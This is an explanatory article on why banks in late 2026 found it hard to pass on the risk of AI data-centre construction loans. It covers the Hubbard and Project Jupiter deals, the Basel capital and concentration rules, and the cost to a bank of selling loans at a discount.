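# Why banks struggled to pass on the risk of AI data-centre loans in late 2026

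## How AI data centres are financed and what bankers reported in October 2026

On 28 October 2026 Bloomberg reported that banks financing the construction of AI data centres were struggling to pass on the risk of their loans. A bank that lends for a data centre plans from the start to keep part of the loan and place the rest with insurers, asset managers and other lenders. The article, "Wall Street's AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply", drew on more than 30 interviews with bankers, asset managers and private-equity executives. They said that raising money for a data centre had become much harder within months, and that the difficulty of passing on the risk was a main reason.

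An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the chips used to train and run AI models. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), the shell costs roughly $8m to $14m per megawatt of power capacity, and the total including chips and servers is $21m to $31m per megawatt. At those prices, a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) campus costs $21bn to $31bn.

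Until 2024 the largest technology companies covered most of their capital spending from the cash their businesses produced. In *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp of Chicago Booth looks at five hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that build or rent most data-centre capacity: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They spent about $380bn in 2025 and expected to spend roughly double that in 2026, which put their spending on course to exceed their operating cash flow. Hepp counts about $520bn of ordinary hyperscaler bonds, which the companies owe directly, and another $250bn or so of loans and other finance tied to particular data centres. The bankers' complaint is mainly about this second kind of debt, which lenders expect to be repaid from one building's rent.

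### One campus in Texas

One example is a campus under construction at Hubbard, Texas. Nexus Data Centers is developing it, the AI company Anthropic has rented it, and Google backs the project. Colliander (2026) reported in *Bankernas AI-larm*, for the Swedish business site Realtid, that a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley was planning in August 2026 to sell off $15bn of debt connected with the campus.

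The developer first finds land and electricity, signs a tenant and invests some of its own money, called equity. It earns the rent left after paying interest to the lenders, plus any increase in the property's value once a tenant is paying. Developers expect this increase to be large. Callanan and Seligson (2025), in *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy*, describe a developer who asked for a loan of 150% of the construction cost, arguing that the finished building would be worth far more once rents began to flow. A loan that size would leave the developer with none of its own money at risk.

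The developer normally borrows through a project company that exists only to own one data centre and owe the debt on it. Lenders get first claim on the building and the rent. In exchange, they usually give up any claim on the developer's other property, unless somebody has signed a guarantee.

Hyperscalers also use project companies, but for a different reason. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* describes an arrangement in which a hyperscaler takes a minority stake in a joint venture, a private-credit firm (an investment firm that lends outside the banking system) takes the majority, and the venture wholly owns the project company. The hyperscaler then rents the data centre. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (the central banks' own bank), explains that this replaces a large upfront payment with years of operating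 expenses and keeps most of the debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The hyperscaler must still pay the rent. Chicago Booth cites a count by the rating agency S&P of about $675bn in leases that hyperscalers had signed but that had not yet begun.

Lenders lend mainly against the lease. Large tenants often sign a triple-net lease, under which they pay the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The project company can then pass nearly all the rent to its creditors, so a bank mainly has to judge whether the tenant will still be paying in ten or fifteen years. This is fairly easy for a hyperscaler with an investment-grade rating (BBB- or better), but much harder for a neocloud, one of the younger companies such as CoreWeave that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out.

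A weaker tenant can rely on a guarantee, a lease or a similar promise from a company that lenders trust. Bankers call this credit support, or a backstop. Anthropic used it to obtain chips in June 2026, in a deal that Chicago Booth describes. The asset managers Apollo and Blackstone created a company to raise $35bn, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the company sells the chips, and the chipmaker Broadcom has promised to cover any debt that the sale doesn't repay. The senior lenders, who are repaid first, therefore charged an interest rate close to what Broadcom itself would pay. Hepp objects that Broadcom makes its money from AI chips, so a slump that stopped Anthropic's payments and flooded the market with used chips would also hurt Broadcom.

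Google has a supporting role at Hubbard, but its backing has not convinced the market that the debt is safe. Colliander describes the debt as junk, meaning rated below investment grade. Many insurers and pension funds can hold little or no junk debt, so the rating rules out some buyers before price is discussed.

### From construction loan to bonds

Banks dominate the building phase because builders spend money gradually. The project company draws a construction loan in stages, as contractors finish work such as the foundations and the power supply. It pays interest on what it has drawn and usually a smaller fee on what it has not. Bond investors hand over the full sum on the first day, so the borrower would owe interest on cash that sat idle for a year or two. Some developers still sell bonds before they have finished building, among them former cryptocurrency miners such as TeraWulf and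 Cipher Mining. Bank loans are also cheaper than private credit, the main alternative, which White & Case said typically costs 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than bank construction debt. On $15bn, that difference is $225m to $300m a year.

A few banks arrange the loan, and they often commit the whole amount themselves so that the developer can order equipment and start work. They then sell shares of the loan to other lenders, which is called syndication. The arrangers earn a fee on the full amount, and each lender earns interest on the share it holds. The arrangers are at risk between promising the money and finding buyers. If other lenders become less willing to buy during those months, the arrangers can sell at a loss or keep the loan.

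In late 2025, banks made an $18bn loan for Project Jupiter, an Oracle-linked campus in New Mexico. 高 reported in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, drawing partly on the Financial Times, that by September 2026 the syndication had stalled and banks were quoting the debt at 89% to 91% of its face value. Selling the whole loan at that price would have lost the lenders between $1.6bn and $2bn. They ended up holding more Oracle-related debt than they had intended. The loan depends on Oracle's credit, so its price fell after S&P cut Oracle's rating to one step above junk in July, even though construction was going ahead.

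Even when the interest is good, a bank has reasons not to keep such a loan whole. If one bank held all $15bn at Hubbard and earned two percentage points more than its own cost of money, it would make $300m a year. If the project then failed and the bank recovered 80 cents on the dollar, it would lose $3bn, or ten years of that income, on a single building with a single tenant. If thirty lenders shared the loan, the same failure would mean a bad quarter for each. An arranger that sells most of a loan can also use its lending capacity again and collect another fee, instead of waiting for repayment. Banks also limit what they will lend to any one borrower or sector, and a few loans of this size can use up those limits. The arranging banks therefore never priced these loans, or staffed for them, on the assumption that they would hold them whole until the last payment.

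The last way for construction lenders to get out of their loans is refinancing. When the building is finished and the tenant is paying, the project company sells bonds or takes out a longer loan and uses the money to repay them. Insurers and pension funds like this stage best because construction is over and the investment resembles a long stream of rent. Some of the debt is securitised, meaning a financier pools it and cuts it into slices, with the riskier slices paying more. Callanan and Seligson wrote in December 2025 that facilities then under construction would need refinancing in three to five years, and that credit might be scarcer by then. At Hubbard, the banks planned to go to the bond market earlier, as soon as the project company had drawn the loans.

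### If the tenant leaves

The banks are worse off if the tenant leaves before the building is finished. The building has never earned rent, and the money already drawn has been spent on concrete and transformers that may suit only the tenant who ordered them. The developer's equity absorbs the first losses, followed by any junior lenders, who agreed to be repaid after the others. The banks must then decide whether to pay for the rest of the work and look for a new tenant, or sell a half-finished site.

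This can happen even if the tenant does not go bankrupt. Many leases let the tenant terminate if the building is late, and Cleary Gottlieb warns that a delay can also leave lenders without a hyperscaler's backstop, which in some deals takes effect only when the lease does. Lenders could then lose both the tenant and the guarantor because of a late grid connection that neither caused. Such delays are fairly common. Projects completed in 2022 had taken five years from requesting a connection to starting operations, compared with less than three years for those completed in 2008. A hyperscaler that is a partner in the joint venture usually agrees to bear cost overruns and delays. Lenders to an independent developer have to check who, if anyone, has agreed to bear them.

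After completion, who bears any losses depends on whether the banks' loans have been refinanced. If they have, the banks have been repaid and the risk has passed to bondholders, who can claim any termination payment the lease provides for, call on the guarantor and try to let the building again. Otherwise, the banks still carry the risk. The wording of the lease now matters more than its length. A ten-year contract gives little protection if the tenant can cancel on 90 days' notice, as Chicago Booth point out. Even a tenant that honours the whole term may decline to renew and move to a newer site with better cooling and cheaper power, so repaying debt that outlasts the lease may depend on finding another tenant.

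In his stress test, Hepp estimates that a severe fall in the value of AI companies would cause $60bn to $140bn of lasting credit losses. Most of these would fall on private-credit funds and the pension plans, endowments and insurers that back them. Banks would lose less because they are usually among the first to be repaid. If a syndication stalls, they keep that priority but hold a larger share of the loan than they had planned, perhaps for years.

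### The evidence behind the Bloomberg report

Thirty-odd interviews are decent support for the general claim that fundraising had become harder, but some of the specific claims have much weaker support. The claim about European banks comes from one unnamed person, the head of technology, media and telecoms lending at a large bank. According to *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026), this banker told Bloomberg that the bank was approaching the limit of what it could lend to the sector, which is good evidence only about that bank. The claim about insurers' reluctance comes from a survey published in May, before the worst of the autumn's troubles.

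In August Jeff Eason, head of investment-grade credit research at the trading firm Citadel Securities, warned that the volume of debt still to come was unprecedented for the market, though the firm did not forecast an imminent credit crunch. 杨 reported in *美国AI债务融资史无前例* that the firm expected borrowing to buy AI chips to exceed $500bn by 2028, and Eason thought investors might have to trim other technology holdings to make room for it.

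An asset manager who complains of too much debt may exaggerate, because the complaint is partly a way to bargain for a higher interest rate. The bankers had less reason to exaggerate, since a reputation for being stuck with loans makes the loans harder to sell.

Other evidence from the same weeks supports this. Twelve days before the Bloomberg article, *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) cited Financial Times figures showing that worldwide AI-related debt issuance had dropped from $113bn in June to $23bn in September. The size of the drop should be treated with caution, because monthly totals are erratic when one package can reach $30bn, and these totals cover far more than data-centre loans. But Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, confirmed on the record that his bank was tightening credit. In November, *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (星島日報, 2026) reported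 that the Dutch bank ING and the French bank Société Générale were trying to sell up to $800m of data-centre debt between them.

The mood had changed since the previous winter. In December 2025 Scott Wilcoxen, who ran digital infrastructure investment banking at JPMorgan, told Callanan and Seligson that "the amount of money that is chasing all this is extraordinary".

Capital was still available in the autumn, however. Ma lists $25bn of new debt for Microsoft and $40bn for SpaceX, and on 2 November Oracle announced plans to raise $20bn in shares and bonds. Analysts at Bank of America argued in late October that capital was still ample for investment-grade companies and for projects with a supplier's backstop. If they are right, the shortage mainly affects developers whose tenants have weak credit and whose projects no stronger company has agreed to support. Project Jupiter does not fit that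 view well, because Oracle still had its investment-grade rating when the banks failed to sell the loan.

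## Why a bank runs out of room to lend

A bank can have plenty of cash and still be unable to make another data-centre loan. Regulators make it fund part of every loan with its shareholders' money, which is scarce. Regulators and the bank's own managers also cap how much it may have at risk with one borrower or one industry. An unsold loan ties up shareholders' money and counts towards these caps, even when the borrower pays its interest on time.

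### The capital behind each loan

Capital is money that a bank does not have to repay, mostly what shareholders have put in and the profits the bank has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. For each loan:

required capital = loan × risk weight × capital ratio

The risk weight is a percentage that reflects how risky regulators consider a type of loan. A bank multiplies each loan by its risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. The capital ratio is the share of risk-weighted assets that the bank must hold as capital. This share varies from bank to bank, and the example here uses 12%.

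Central bankers and supervisors from the main financial centres agree minimum standards for international banks, including a set of standard weights. In the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, project finance (a loan that the lender expects one project's revenue to repay) has a weight of 130% until the project is operating. A $1bn construction loan therefore needs $1bn × 1.30 × 0.12, or $156m of capital. Other ways of lending the same $1bn need different amounts:

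| Loan of $1bn | Risk weight | Capital at a 12% ratio |
|---|---|---|
| To a company rated A | 50% | $60m |
| To a company rated BBB | 75% | $90m |
| To an operating project of high quality | 80% | $96m |
| To any other operating project | 100% | $120m |
| To a project not yet operating | 130% | $156m |
| For developing commercial property | 150% | $180m |

A bank needs well under half as much capital to lend directly to an A-rated hyperscaler as to lend to a project company building for the same hyperscaler. The last row could apply because a data centre is a building as well as infrastructure. If a supervisor decides that the loan finances property development, the bank needs another $24m of capital for each $1bn lent.

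The risk weight drops below 130% only when the project earns enough to cover its remaining obligations and its long-term debt is declining. A bank stuck with a construction loan on a finished data centre would still apply 130% if the borrower was paying only the interest.

The 80% weight is harder to get. The main customer must be a public body or a company with a weight of 80% or less, which for a rated company means investment grade. That customer, or another equally strong one, must also protect the lenders from losses if the project ends early. A neocloud with a junk rating fails the credit test. Oracle would still have passed after S&P's July downgrade, but would fail if it were cut one more notch. A lease that lets the tenant cancel if the building is late can also rule out the 80% weight, unless a financially strong party has agreed to cover the lenders' losses.

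The capital requirement also grows as the developer draws the loan, because a bank generally counts only 40% of the money it has promised but not yet paid out. The $1bn loan needs about $62m of capital at signing, $109m when half is drawn, and the full $156m when all of it is drawn. A bank that signed many construction loans in 2025 will therefore need more capital for them in 2026 and 2027, even if it signs no new ones.

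These sums are illustrations. Many large banks calculate their own weights with models that their supervisors have approved, and American banks were still waiting in July 2026 for the final US version of the latest Basel standards.

At the same two-point margin as in the Hubbard example, the bank earns $20m a year on the $1bn loan, or about 13% on the $156m it ties up, before salaries, tax and any losses. If it sells four-fifths of the loan, it ties up only $31m and still keeps its arrangement fee on the whole $1bn. Selling therefore makes financial sense even for a bank that is confident of being repaid.

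A bank short of capital can keep more of its profit, issue shares or lend less to other industries. All of these cost shareholders something, so the capital rule mainly makes data-centre loans expensive and rarely forbids one outright. A bank with $10bn of spare capital could support about $64bn of construction loans, but a large bank would probably reach a concentration limit well before that.

### One tenant behind several borrowers

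The capital formula takes no account of concentration. Ten $1bn loans to unrelated companies need the same capital as one $10bn loan to a single company, if all the loans have the same risk weight. The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* addresses this with a separate rule that a bank's exposure to one borrower, or one group of connected borrowers, must not exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital "at all times". Tier 1 is the capital that absorbs losses while the bank is still in business, chiefly shareholders' equity. A bank that breaks the limit must tell its supervisor immediately and correct the breach rapidly.

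Under the 25% limit, a bank would need $60bn of Tier 1 capital to hold all $15bn of the Hubbard debt once the borrower had drawn it. Project Jupiter's $18bn would require $72bn. Cash collateral and eligible guarantees reduce the exposure under the rule, but real-estate collateral, including the building itself, does not.

Borrowers count as connected if one controls the others, or if trouble at one would probably leave another unable to repay. Under the second test, banks must consider whether a borrower gets at least half its annual receipts from the other party. The committee gives the example of a property owner and a tenant who pays a significant part of the rent. A project company with one hyperscaler as its tenant fits that description almost exactly.

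Hyperscalers' joint ventures don't avoid the problem. Holding more than 50% of the votes automatically counts as control, so a hyperscaler with a minority stake may escape that part of the test, but the venture still depends on the rent it pays as tenant.

There is no rent to measure before a data centre opens. But banks must also consider whether two borrowers expect to repay their loans from the same source and have no other income to repay them with. This is true of two half-built campuses waiting for the same tenant, even if their developers have never dealt with each other.

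For example, a bank with $40bn of Tier 1 capital has a limit of $10bn. If it has lent $3bn to each of three project companies with the same technology company as their tenant, each loan equals 7.5% of Tier 1, less than the 10% at which the committee calls an exposure large. Together the loans come to $9bn. If the bank has also lent the tenant $1.5bn directly, the tenant and the project companies owe it $10.5bn as a group, which puts the bank over its limit.

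As an exception, the bank need not combine the borrowers if it can show its supervisor that the landlord could survive the tenant's default by finding another customer in reasonable time. When computing capacity is scarce, that argument is plausible for a finished building near a city. It is much weaker for a remote site, or for one whose cooling and power suit a single tenant's chips. It is also weaker if the tenant defaulted because of a slump in AI, since other possible tenants would probably be cutting back at the same time.

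Small loans can also escape attention because banks may check them less closely. The committee expects a bank to look for economic links whenever its exposure to one borrower exceeds 5% of Tier 1, which is $2bn for the bank in the example, but allows a lighter approach below that. The European Banking Authority uses the same threshold and accepts, in its *Guidelines on connected clients*, that finding every dependency is inherently difficult. With data centres, though, the bank has usually read the lease before lending and knows who pays the rent.

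When a bank uses an eligible guarantee to reduce its exposure to a project company, it must record an exposure to the guarantor. If Google, say, guarantees several campuses with different tenants, the loans to all of them can count against the bank's limit for Google. The same rule applies to protection from an insurer, so a bank can also run short of room under its limits for insurers.

### The limits banks set for themselves

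The Basel rule limits lending to connected borrowers but not to a whole industry. A bank could comply while lending to fifty data centres with unrelated tenants, even though a collapse in demand for computing could hurt most of them. Banks therefore set their own limits for sectors, and often set limits for single borrowers that are stricter than the Basel rule.

Banks showed signs of concern about these exposures almost a year before the October interviews. In December 2025 Fortune (2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that Morgan Stanley had held early talks with investors about taking on some of the risk of its loans to AI-infrastructure businesses. On 3 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that several banks were doing something similar. MT Newswires' *JPMorgan Chase, Other Major Banks Seek to Offload Risks* (2026) lists JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and the Japanese banks SMBC and MUFG.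 The newspaper's unnamed sources said the banks wanted to reduce their exposure to large single borrowers and free capacity for new loans.

The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, another summary of the Financial Times article, reports that banks were hitting their internal limits on concentration because individual loans had become so large. One package for Oracle-linked campuses came to $38bn. In Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt*, Matthew Moniot of the investment firm Man Group describes the amounts as "out of scale to anything we've thought about, ever". Moniot helps run a business that takes on credit risk from banks, and such investors can charge more when banks are eager to sell. Still, the four banks' search for buyers fits his description.

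In July 2026 Crédit Agricole tried to sell about HK$150m ($19m) of a Hong Kong data-centre loan because it had reached its own limit on lending to the sector, according to 中财网's *香港数据中心贷款出售案 凸显银行融资上限* (2026). The loan dated from 2023 and the borrower was the property group ESR. Selling $19m would free very little room at a bank of that size, which suggests that Crédit Agricole was enforcing the limit strictly. It was offering the loan to other banks, which may have had limits of their own.

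Andrew Ashman, who runs Asia-Pacific loan syndication at Barclays, described the same pressure on the record. He said in 金融界's *巴克莱：亚洲数据中心数十亿美元借贷将银行推向极限* (2026) that lenders in the region were reporting large exposures to data centres and might favour borrowers they knew or deals that paid more. The Thai news site posttoday (2026) carried the same story, crediting Bloomberg. Ashman's job is to find lenders for new loans, so he had little to gain from saying that they were close to their limits.

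The limits filled quickly because lending grew much faster than bank capital normally does. By late July 2026, companies worldwide had raised $334.5bn in bonds and loans for AI infrastructure that year, nearly twice the total for all of 2025, according to 中财网. A sector limit set as a share of a bank's capital grows only as fast as that capital, so a bank that kept the same share of a doubling market would soon reach its limit.

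Only some of these limits are law. The Basel standards take effect when national authorities write them into their own rules, which may be stricter. A bank then cannot exempt itself from the 25% limit or the minimum capital ratio, so it can only raise capital or shrink its exposure. Other limits come from the extra capital a bank chooses to hold above the minimum.

American supervisors also use a softer test for commercial property lending, which includes construction loans. According to *US banks’ CRE lending hits record in H1 despite sector stress*, a bank may face closer scrutiny if this lending exceeds 300% of its Tier 1 capital plus loan-loss allowances and has grown by at least half in three years. Exceeding these thresholds is not in itself a breach.

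A bank can raise an internal sector limit whenever its board or risk managers agree. The limits in the Financial Times and Crédit Agricole reports were internal, so those banks could probably have lent more if they had been willing to take the risk. But managers set such limits in calmer times to restrain lending in a boom, and raising them just as the loans became hard to sell would defeat the purpose. The European Central Bank was also discussing a review of such lending in November, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Considers Review of Banks’ Data Center Lending Risks* (2026), so a euro-area bank that raised its limit might soon have had to defend the decision to inspectors.

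### Five months to pass on a loan

A bank at its limit can still make new loans if it gets rid of old ones, but the longer this takes, the fewer it can make. The unnamed European banker who told Bloomberg that the bank was near its lending limit also said that selling debt or transferring its risk can take five months. Until the sale or transfer is complete, the bank cannot use that capital for new loans. Five months may be longer than the average, since the banker said only that it can take that long.

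The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a bank has $2bn of room for loans that it intends to pass on, and everything else is full:

new loans in a year = room for unsold loans × 12 ÷ months needed to place them

If placing a loan takes five months, the bank can use its $2bn of room 2.4 times a year and make $4.8bn of new loans. It could make $9.6bn if placing a loan took two and a half months, but only $2.4bn if it took ten. The bank has the same capital and the same opinion of AI in all three cases. To lend $9.6bn a year with a five-month delay, it would have to set aside $4bn of room instead of $2bn.

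Construction loans make a slow sale more dangerous. Under the Basel large-exposures rule, banks generally count undrawn commitments at 40%, just as they do for capital. A $5bn commitment starts as a $2bn exposure and grows to $5bn as the developer draws the money. A bank might sign it expecting to sell half within a few months. If the sale is delayed while construction stays on schedule, the bank could exceed the 25% limit without making another loan.

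The $4.8bn figure also depends on the bank passing on everything. Buyers often want the bank to keep a share of each loan, so that it loses money too if the loan goes bad. If it keeps a fifth, those shares will fill its $2bn limit once it has lent $10bn in total, however quickly it sells the rest. After that, it needs repayments, more capital or a higher limit before it can lend again.

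## Selling the loans to other lenders and to bond investors

A bank can get out of a data-centre loan completely in two ways. It can sell its share to another lender, or the project company can sell bonds and use the proceeds to repay the bank. If the bank sells its share below par, it takes the loss. If the project company refinances with bonds, the bank normally gets all its money back, and the company pays a higher interest rate to compensate investors for their doubts.

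### How a bank sells a loan

The seller first checks which buyers the loan agreement allows. It then approaches likely buyers, mostly other banks, credit funds and insurers. They sign confidentiality agreements and read the lease, the construction budget and the engineers' progress reports.

Most sellers negotiate privately, one loan at a time. ING reportedly chose an auction instead when it offered a dozen data-centre loans in November 2026. *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the method, which traders call "bids wanted in competition". The holder posts a list of loans, and buyers submit sealed prices by a deadline. This can attract offers for many loans at once, but rivals also learn that the bank is selling.

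After agreeing on a price, the buyer and seller may still need the borrower's consent. They usually also need approval from the agent, the bank that collects payments and keeps the list of lenders. During construction, the borrower has reason to be choosy because the buyer takes over the duty to pay its share of future drawings. If the buyer can't pay, contractors may stop work. Many funds don't want to keep cash ready for years to meet that duty, so the most likely buyers of a half-drawn loan are other banks, which may be near their own limits.

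Loan agreements commonly allow a lender to sell its share to another lender in the same loan without the borrower's consent. The financial news service ION Analytics reported one such sale outside the data-centre market. Hua Nan Commercial Bank of Taiwan was the only lender to refuse a one-year extension of a loan on a Shanghai office building. It sold its $15.5m share to a fellow lender, CTBC Bank, for about half its face value, and Hua Nan's parent company disclosed a loss of $7.44m. The other lenders could then go ahead with the extension.

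In a full transfer, the buyer takes over the seller's rights and duties, and the agent changes the list of lenders. If the borrower refuses consent, the bank can sometimes sell a participation instead, in which the buyer pays for a share of the interest and repayments. The original bank stays on the list and must still fund future drawings, so it gets less relief than from a full transfer.

A bank that sells a loan for less than its value in the accounts loses the difference, and it may have to report that loss well before the sale is complete. HSBC, for instance, wrote down a portfolio of French loans, mostly mortgages, by €1.2bn early in 2025. Bloomberg's *HSBC Sells French Loan Portfolio to Its Former France Subsidiary* (2025) reported a preliminary deal that July to sell the €6.7bn portfolio, with completion due in the fourth quarter. Between the write-down and the transfer, a bank has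 taken the loss but still needs capital for the loan.

Arrangers can sell a new loan slightly below face value without losing money, because their fee covers the difference. An arranger that earned a 2% fee breaks even at 98 cents on the dollar. By 2026 the discounts on several data-centre loans were much larger.

### Oracle's sites in Texas and Wisconsin

The largest of these loans was a $38bn package for two campuses leased to Oracle, one in Texas and one in Wisconsin. By May 2026 the banks had spent more than six months selling it on. Some articles in October reported this as if it were new, but because it dates from May, it is not evidence that the market worsened in the autumn.

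The banks shared out part of the risk. 星島日報, citing the Financial Times, reported that dozens of banks had provided more than $56bn of construction debt in 2025 for the Texas and Wisconsin sites and Project Jupiter in New Mexico. About $18bn of that was for Jupiter and $38bn for the other two sites. But many of these lenders had expected to sell more of their portion of the loans. In August 2026 they were still looking for buyers, and in November sellers were quoting the Texas and Wisconsin loans at a little over 90 cents on the dollar.

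A price in the low 90s could partly reflect the extra return that lenders wanted on any data-centre debt by then, and does not necessarily mean that investors expect Oracle to default. If interest rates on similar loans rise after a bank has signed one, a buyer will pay less for the old loan even if the borrower's prospects have not changed. For example, a loan with four years left that pays 7% a year yields about 10% if bought at 90 cents on the dollar, counting both the interest and the gain when the borrower repays in full.

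### The plan to refinance Hubbard with bonds

At Hubbard in Texas, the banks led by Morgan Stanley wanted to avoid such discounts by having the project company sell bonds. The Financial Times reported the plan on 5 August. According to a summary by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the banks expected to split the $15bn into several bonds and possibly place some of it in the leveraged-loan market, where funds buy loans to companies with junk ratings. The Google-designed chips for the campus needed separate financing.

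If investors bought the bonds, the banks would be repaid in full, and the project company would pay any extra interest needed to attract reluctant investors. Each extra percentage point on $15bn would cost it $150m a year. If the rent could not cover the interest, the refinancing would fail and the banks would keep the loan.

Investors were more reluctant because Google's support was to begin only when the campus was complete. Bondholders who bought earlier would bear the risk of delays and cost overruns, which was the main reason for the expected junk rating. If the banks had waited until completion to sell the bonds, Google's support might have attracted more cautious buyers at a lower rate. But the banks would have had to hold the growing loan throughout construction, which they were trying to avoid.

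The developer also planned to build its own gas-fired power station to avoid waiting for a grid connection, so investors would have to assess a power plant as well as a data centre. Wallstreetcn compares this with Project Walleye, a Meta data centre with its own power supply, which had to offer investors a higher yield to compensate for the extra risk.

The article describes bonds as faster and cheaper than bank loans for projects of this size. This is plausible for a finished building with a strong tenant, but less so for a half-built campus with a junk rating. The article also covers only what the banks intended to do, so it can't show that investors were willing to buy $15bn of this debt at a rate the project could afford.

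Three months later the plan looked harder to carry out. Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, reported on 6 November that junk bonds linked to data-centre developers such as CoreWeave and Galaxy Digital had led a fall in the high-yield market. In Texas, the newly elected governor had called for an immediate halt to data-centre construction. Bond investors considering Hubbard now had to allow for the risk that the state would stop the work.

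### New Mexico: quoted prices and a sale

Project Jupiter is part of Stargate, the data-centre programme led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. By September 2026 the syndication of the project's loan to other lenders had stalled, and banks were quoting the loan at around 90 cents on the dollar.

A quote is much weaker evidence than a sale. A dealer quotes the price at which it might buy or sell, often for only a few million dollars, and can withdraw the quote. A quote of 90 cents on the dollar suggests that dealers no longer considered the loan worth par, but it doesn't show that a bank could have sold $300m at that price, let alone that all the lenders could have done so together. The lack of sales could mean that buyers would pay only a lower price, or that holders who expected full repayment refused to sell at 90 cents.

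In October banks sold a separate $5bn data-centre loan, for Volta, at a yield above 11%. This sale is better evidence about the market than the New Mexico quotes because buyers committed money. It suggests investors would still buy a multi-billion-dollar loan if the return was high enough. At an 11% yield, the four-year, 7% loan in the earlier example would sell for about 88 cents on the dollar.

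With a new loan, though, the arrangers may be able to pass much of the cost to the borrower by raising the interest rate before they sell. The lenders to Project Jupiter had agreed their terms in late 2025, so they could offer a buyer a higher yield only by accepting a lower price, unless the borrower agreed to pay more.

The Star's *HSBC sold US$300mil troubled data centre loan at discount* (2026) reported on 17 November that HSBC had sold about $300m of the New Mexico loan at a steep discount that month. A day later 星島日報, again citing the Financial Times, reported that debt from the same project would probably sell for around 85 cents on the dollar. At that price HSBC would have lost about $45m.

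The project's prospects worsened between the September quotes of about 90 cents and the later sale at 85 cents. On 10 September Oracle described the New Mexico campus as "definitely on track", according to Ehsan. By early November it had sent the developer a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events outside its control had disrupted the agreement. The sale price reflects that news, so it doesn't show whether a large seller could have got about 90 cents in September.

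HSBC's finance chief had called its lending to data centres "very small", Jiemian News reported on 27 October, so the bank did not appear to be selling because these loans threatened it as a whole. In September HSBC had been considering a risk transfer on more than $1bn of AI-infrastructure loans, according to now財經's *AI融資丨滙控傳通過SRT交易對沖數據中心貸款風險*. A $300m sale is large relative to that amount but tiny for a bank of HSBC's size.

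### The ING and Société Générale sales

ING's auction tested what buyers would pay for a wider range of loans. International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026) described 12 loans worth about $500m in total, with bids of at least $10m due by 19 November. The borrowers included the data-centre operators Vantage and CyrusOne. Only $25m of the total was for Project Jupiter in New Mexico, so weak bids overall would have suggested trouble well beyond that project.

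When 星島日報 reported on the sales on 18 November, Société Générale was seeking buyers for about $300m of loans to Oracle's Texas and Wisconsin sites, and ING was still taking bids. Neither bank had completed its sale, and the prices in the article were quotes and expectations.

The loans on offer had different prices even though all three depended on the same tenant, Oracle, being able to pay. The Texas and Wisconsin loans were priced above 90 cents on the dollar, and the New Mexico debt at about 85. The gap probably reflects delays in approving New Mexico's power supply, though differences in interest rates or repayment dates could account for some of it.

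People familiar with the sales told the Financial Times that the banks were managing their portfolios and were not rushing to escape bad loans. Sellers have an interest in saying this, because buyers offer less when a seller seems desperate. But the quotes above 90 cents give the claim some support, and the banks had begun trying to sell months earlier. They sped up their efforts after the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections raised fears of stricter rules for data centres. They also wanted to tidy their accounts before the end of the year, and the Bank of England and the European Central Bank had begun reviewing banks' exposure to data centres.

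ING had not confirmed the auction when Ehsan wrote about it, and nobody had said that any of the 12 loans were in trouble. But offering so many data-centre loans at once was unusual, and Cailian Press called the auction one of the first to consist entirely of such debt.

### What a discount costs the bank

A bank short of capital may gain very little from selling below par. Suppose it sells a fully drawn $300m construction loan at 85 cents. It loses $45m. At a 130% risk weight and a 12% capital ratio, it also frees the $46.8m of capital it had to hold for the loan. But the loss comes out of shareholders' money, so the bank has only $1.8m more spare capital than before:

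change in spare capital = loan × (risk weight × capital ratio − discount)

The result is very sensitive to the price:

| Sale price | Loss on $300m | Capital freed | Change in spare capital | New construction loans this supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cents | $0 | $46.8m | +$46.8m | $300m |
| 95 cents | $15m | $46.8m | +$31.8m | $204m |
| 90 cents | $30m | $46.8m | +$16.8m | $108m |
| 85 cents | $45m | $46.8m | +$1.8m | $12m |
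| 80 cents | $60m | $46.8m | −$13.2m | none |

At 90 cents the bank gains more than nine times as much spare capital as at 85. Below the break-even price of 84.4 cents, selling the loan leaves it with less spare capital than keeping it. HSBC's reported sale was therefore probably close to break-even, if its risk weight and capital ratio were similar to those in the example.

These figures leave out tax and earlier write-downs. If the bank's tax bill fell by a quarter of the loss, selling at 85 cents would add about $13m of spare capital instead of $1.8m. If the bank had already set aside $20m for losses on this loan, the sale would add only $25m to its losses, but the earlier $20m would already have reduced its profits.

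The break-even price is higher for safer loans because selling them frees less capital. It is 88 cents for a loan to an operating project with a 100% risk weight. A bank that moved a loan to the 100% weight when the building opened would therefore lose capital by selling at 85 cents, a price that would have been just acceptable during construction.

Selling a loan before the borrower has drawn all the money can be worse for the bank's capital. Suppose the bank has promised $300m but lent only $100m so far. A buyer paying 85 cents on the dollar gives the bank $85m for the part already lent. The buyer must also lend the remaining $200m in full, even though the market values the loan at 85 cents on the dollar, so it normally asks the bank for $30m in compensation. The bank is left with $55m for the $100m it lent, a loss of $45m. The sale frees only $28m of capital, because the bank had to count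 just 40% of the undrawn $200m when working out how much capital it needed. Its spare capital therefore falls by about $17m at first, although it avoids having to find more as construction continues.

One reason a bank might still accept 85 cents is to free up room under its concentration limits. Selling the whole $300m frees $300m of room under the limits for one tenant or sector, whatever the price. A bank with plenty of capital but no room left for Oracle could find that worth a $45m loss if it had better-paying loans waiting.

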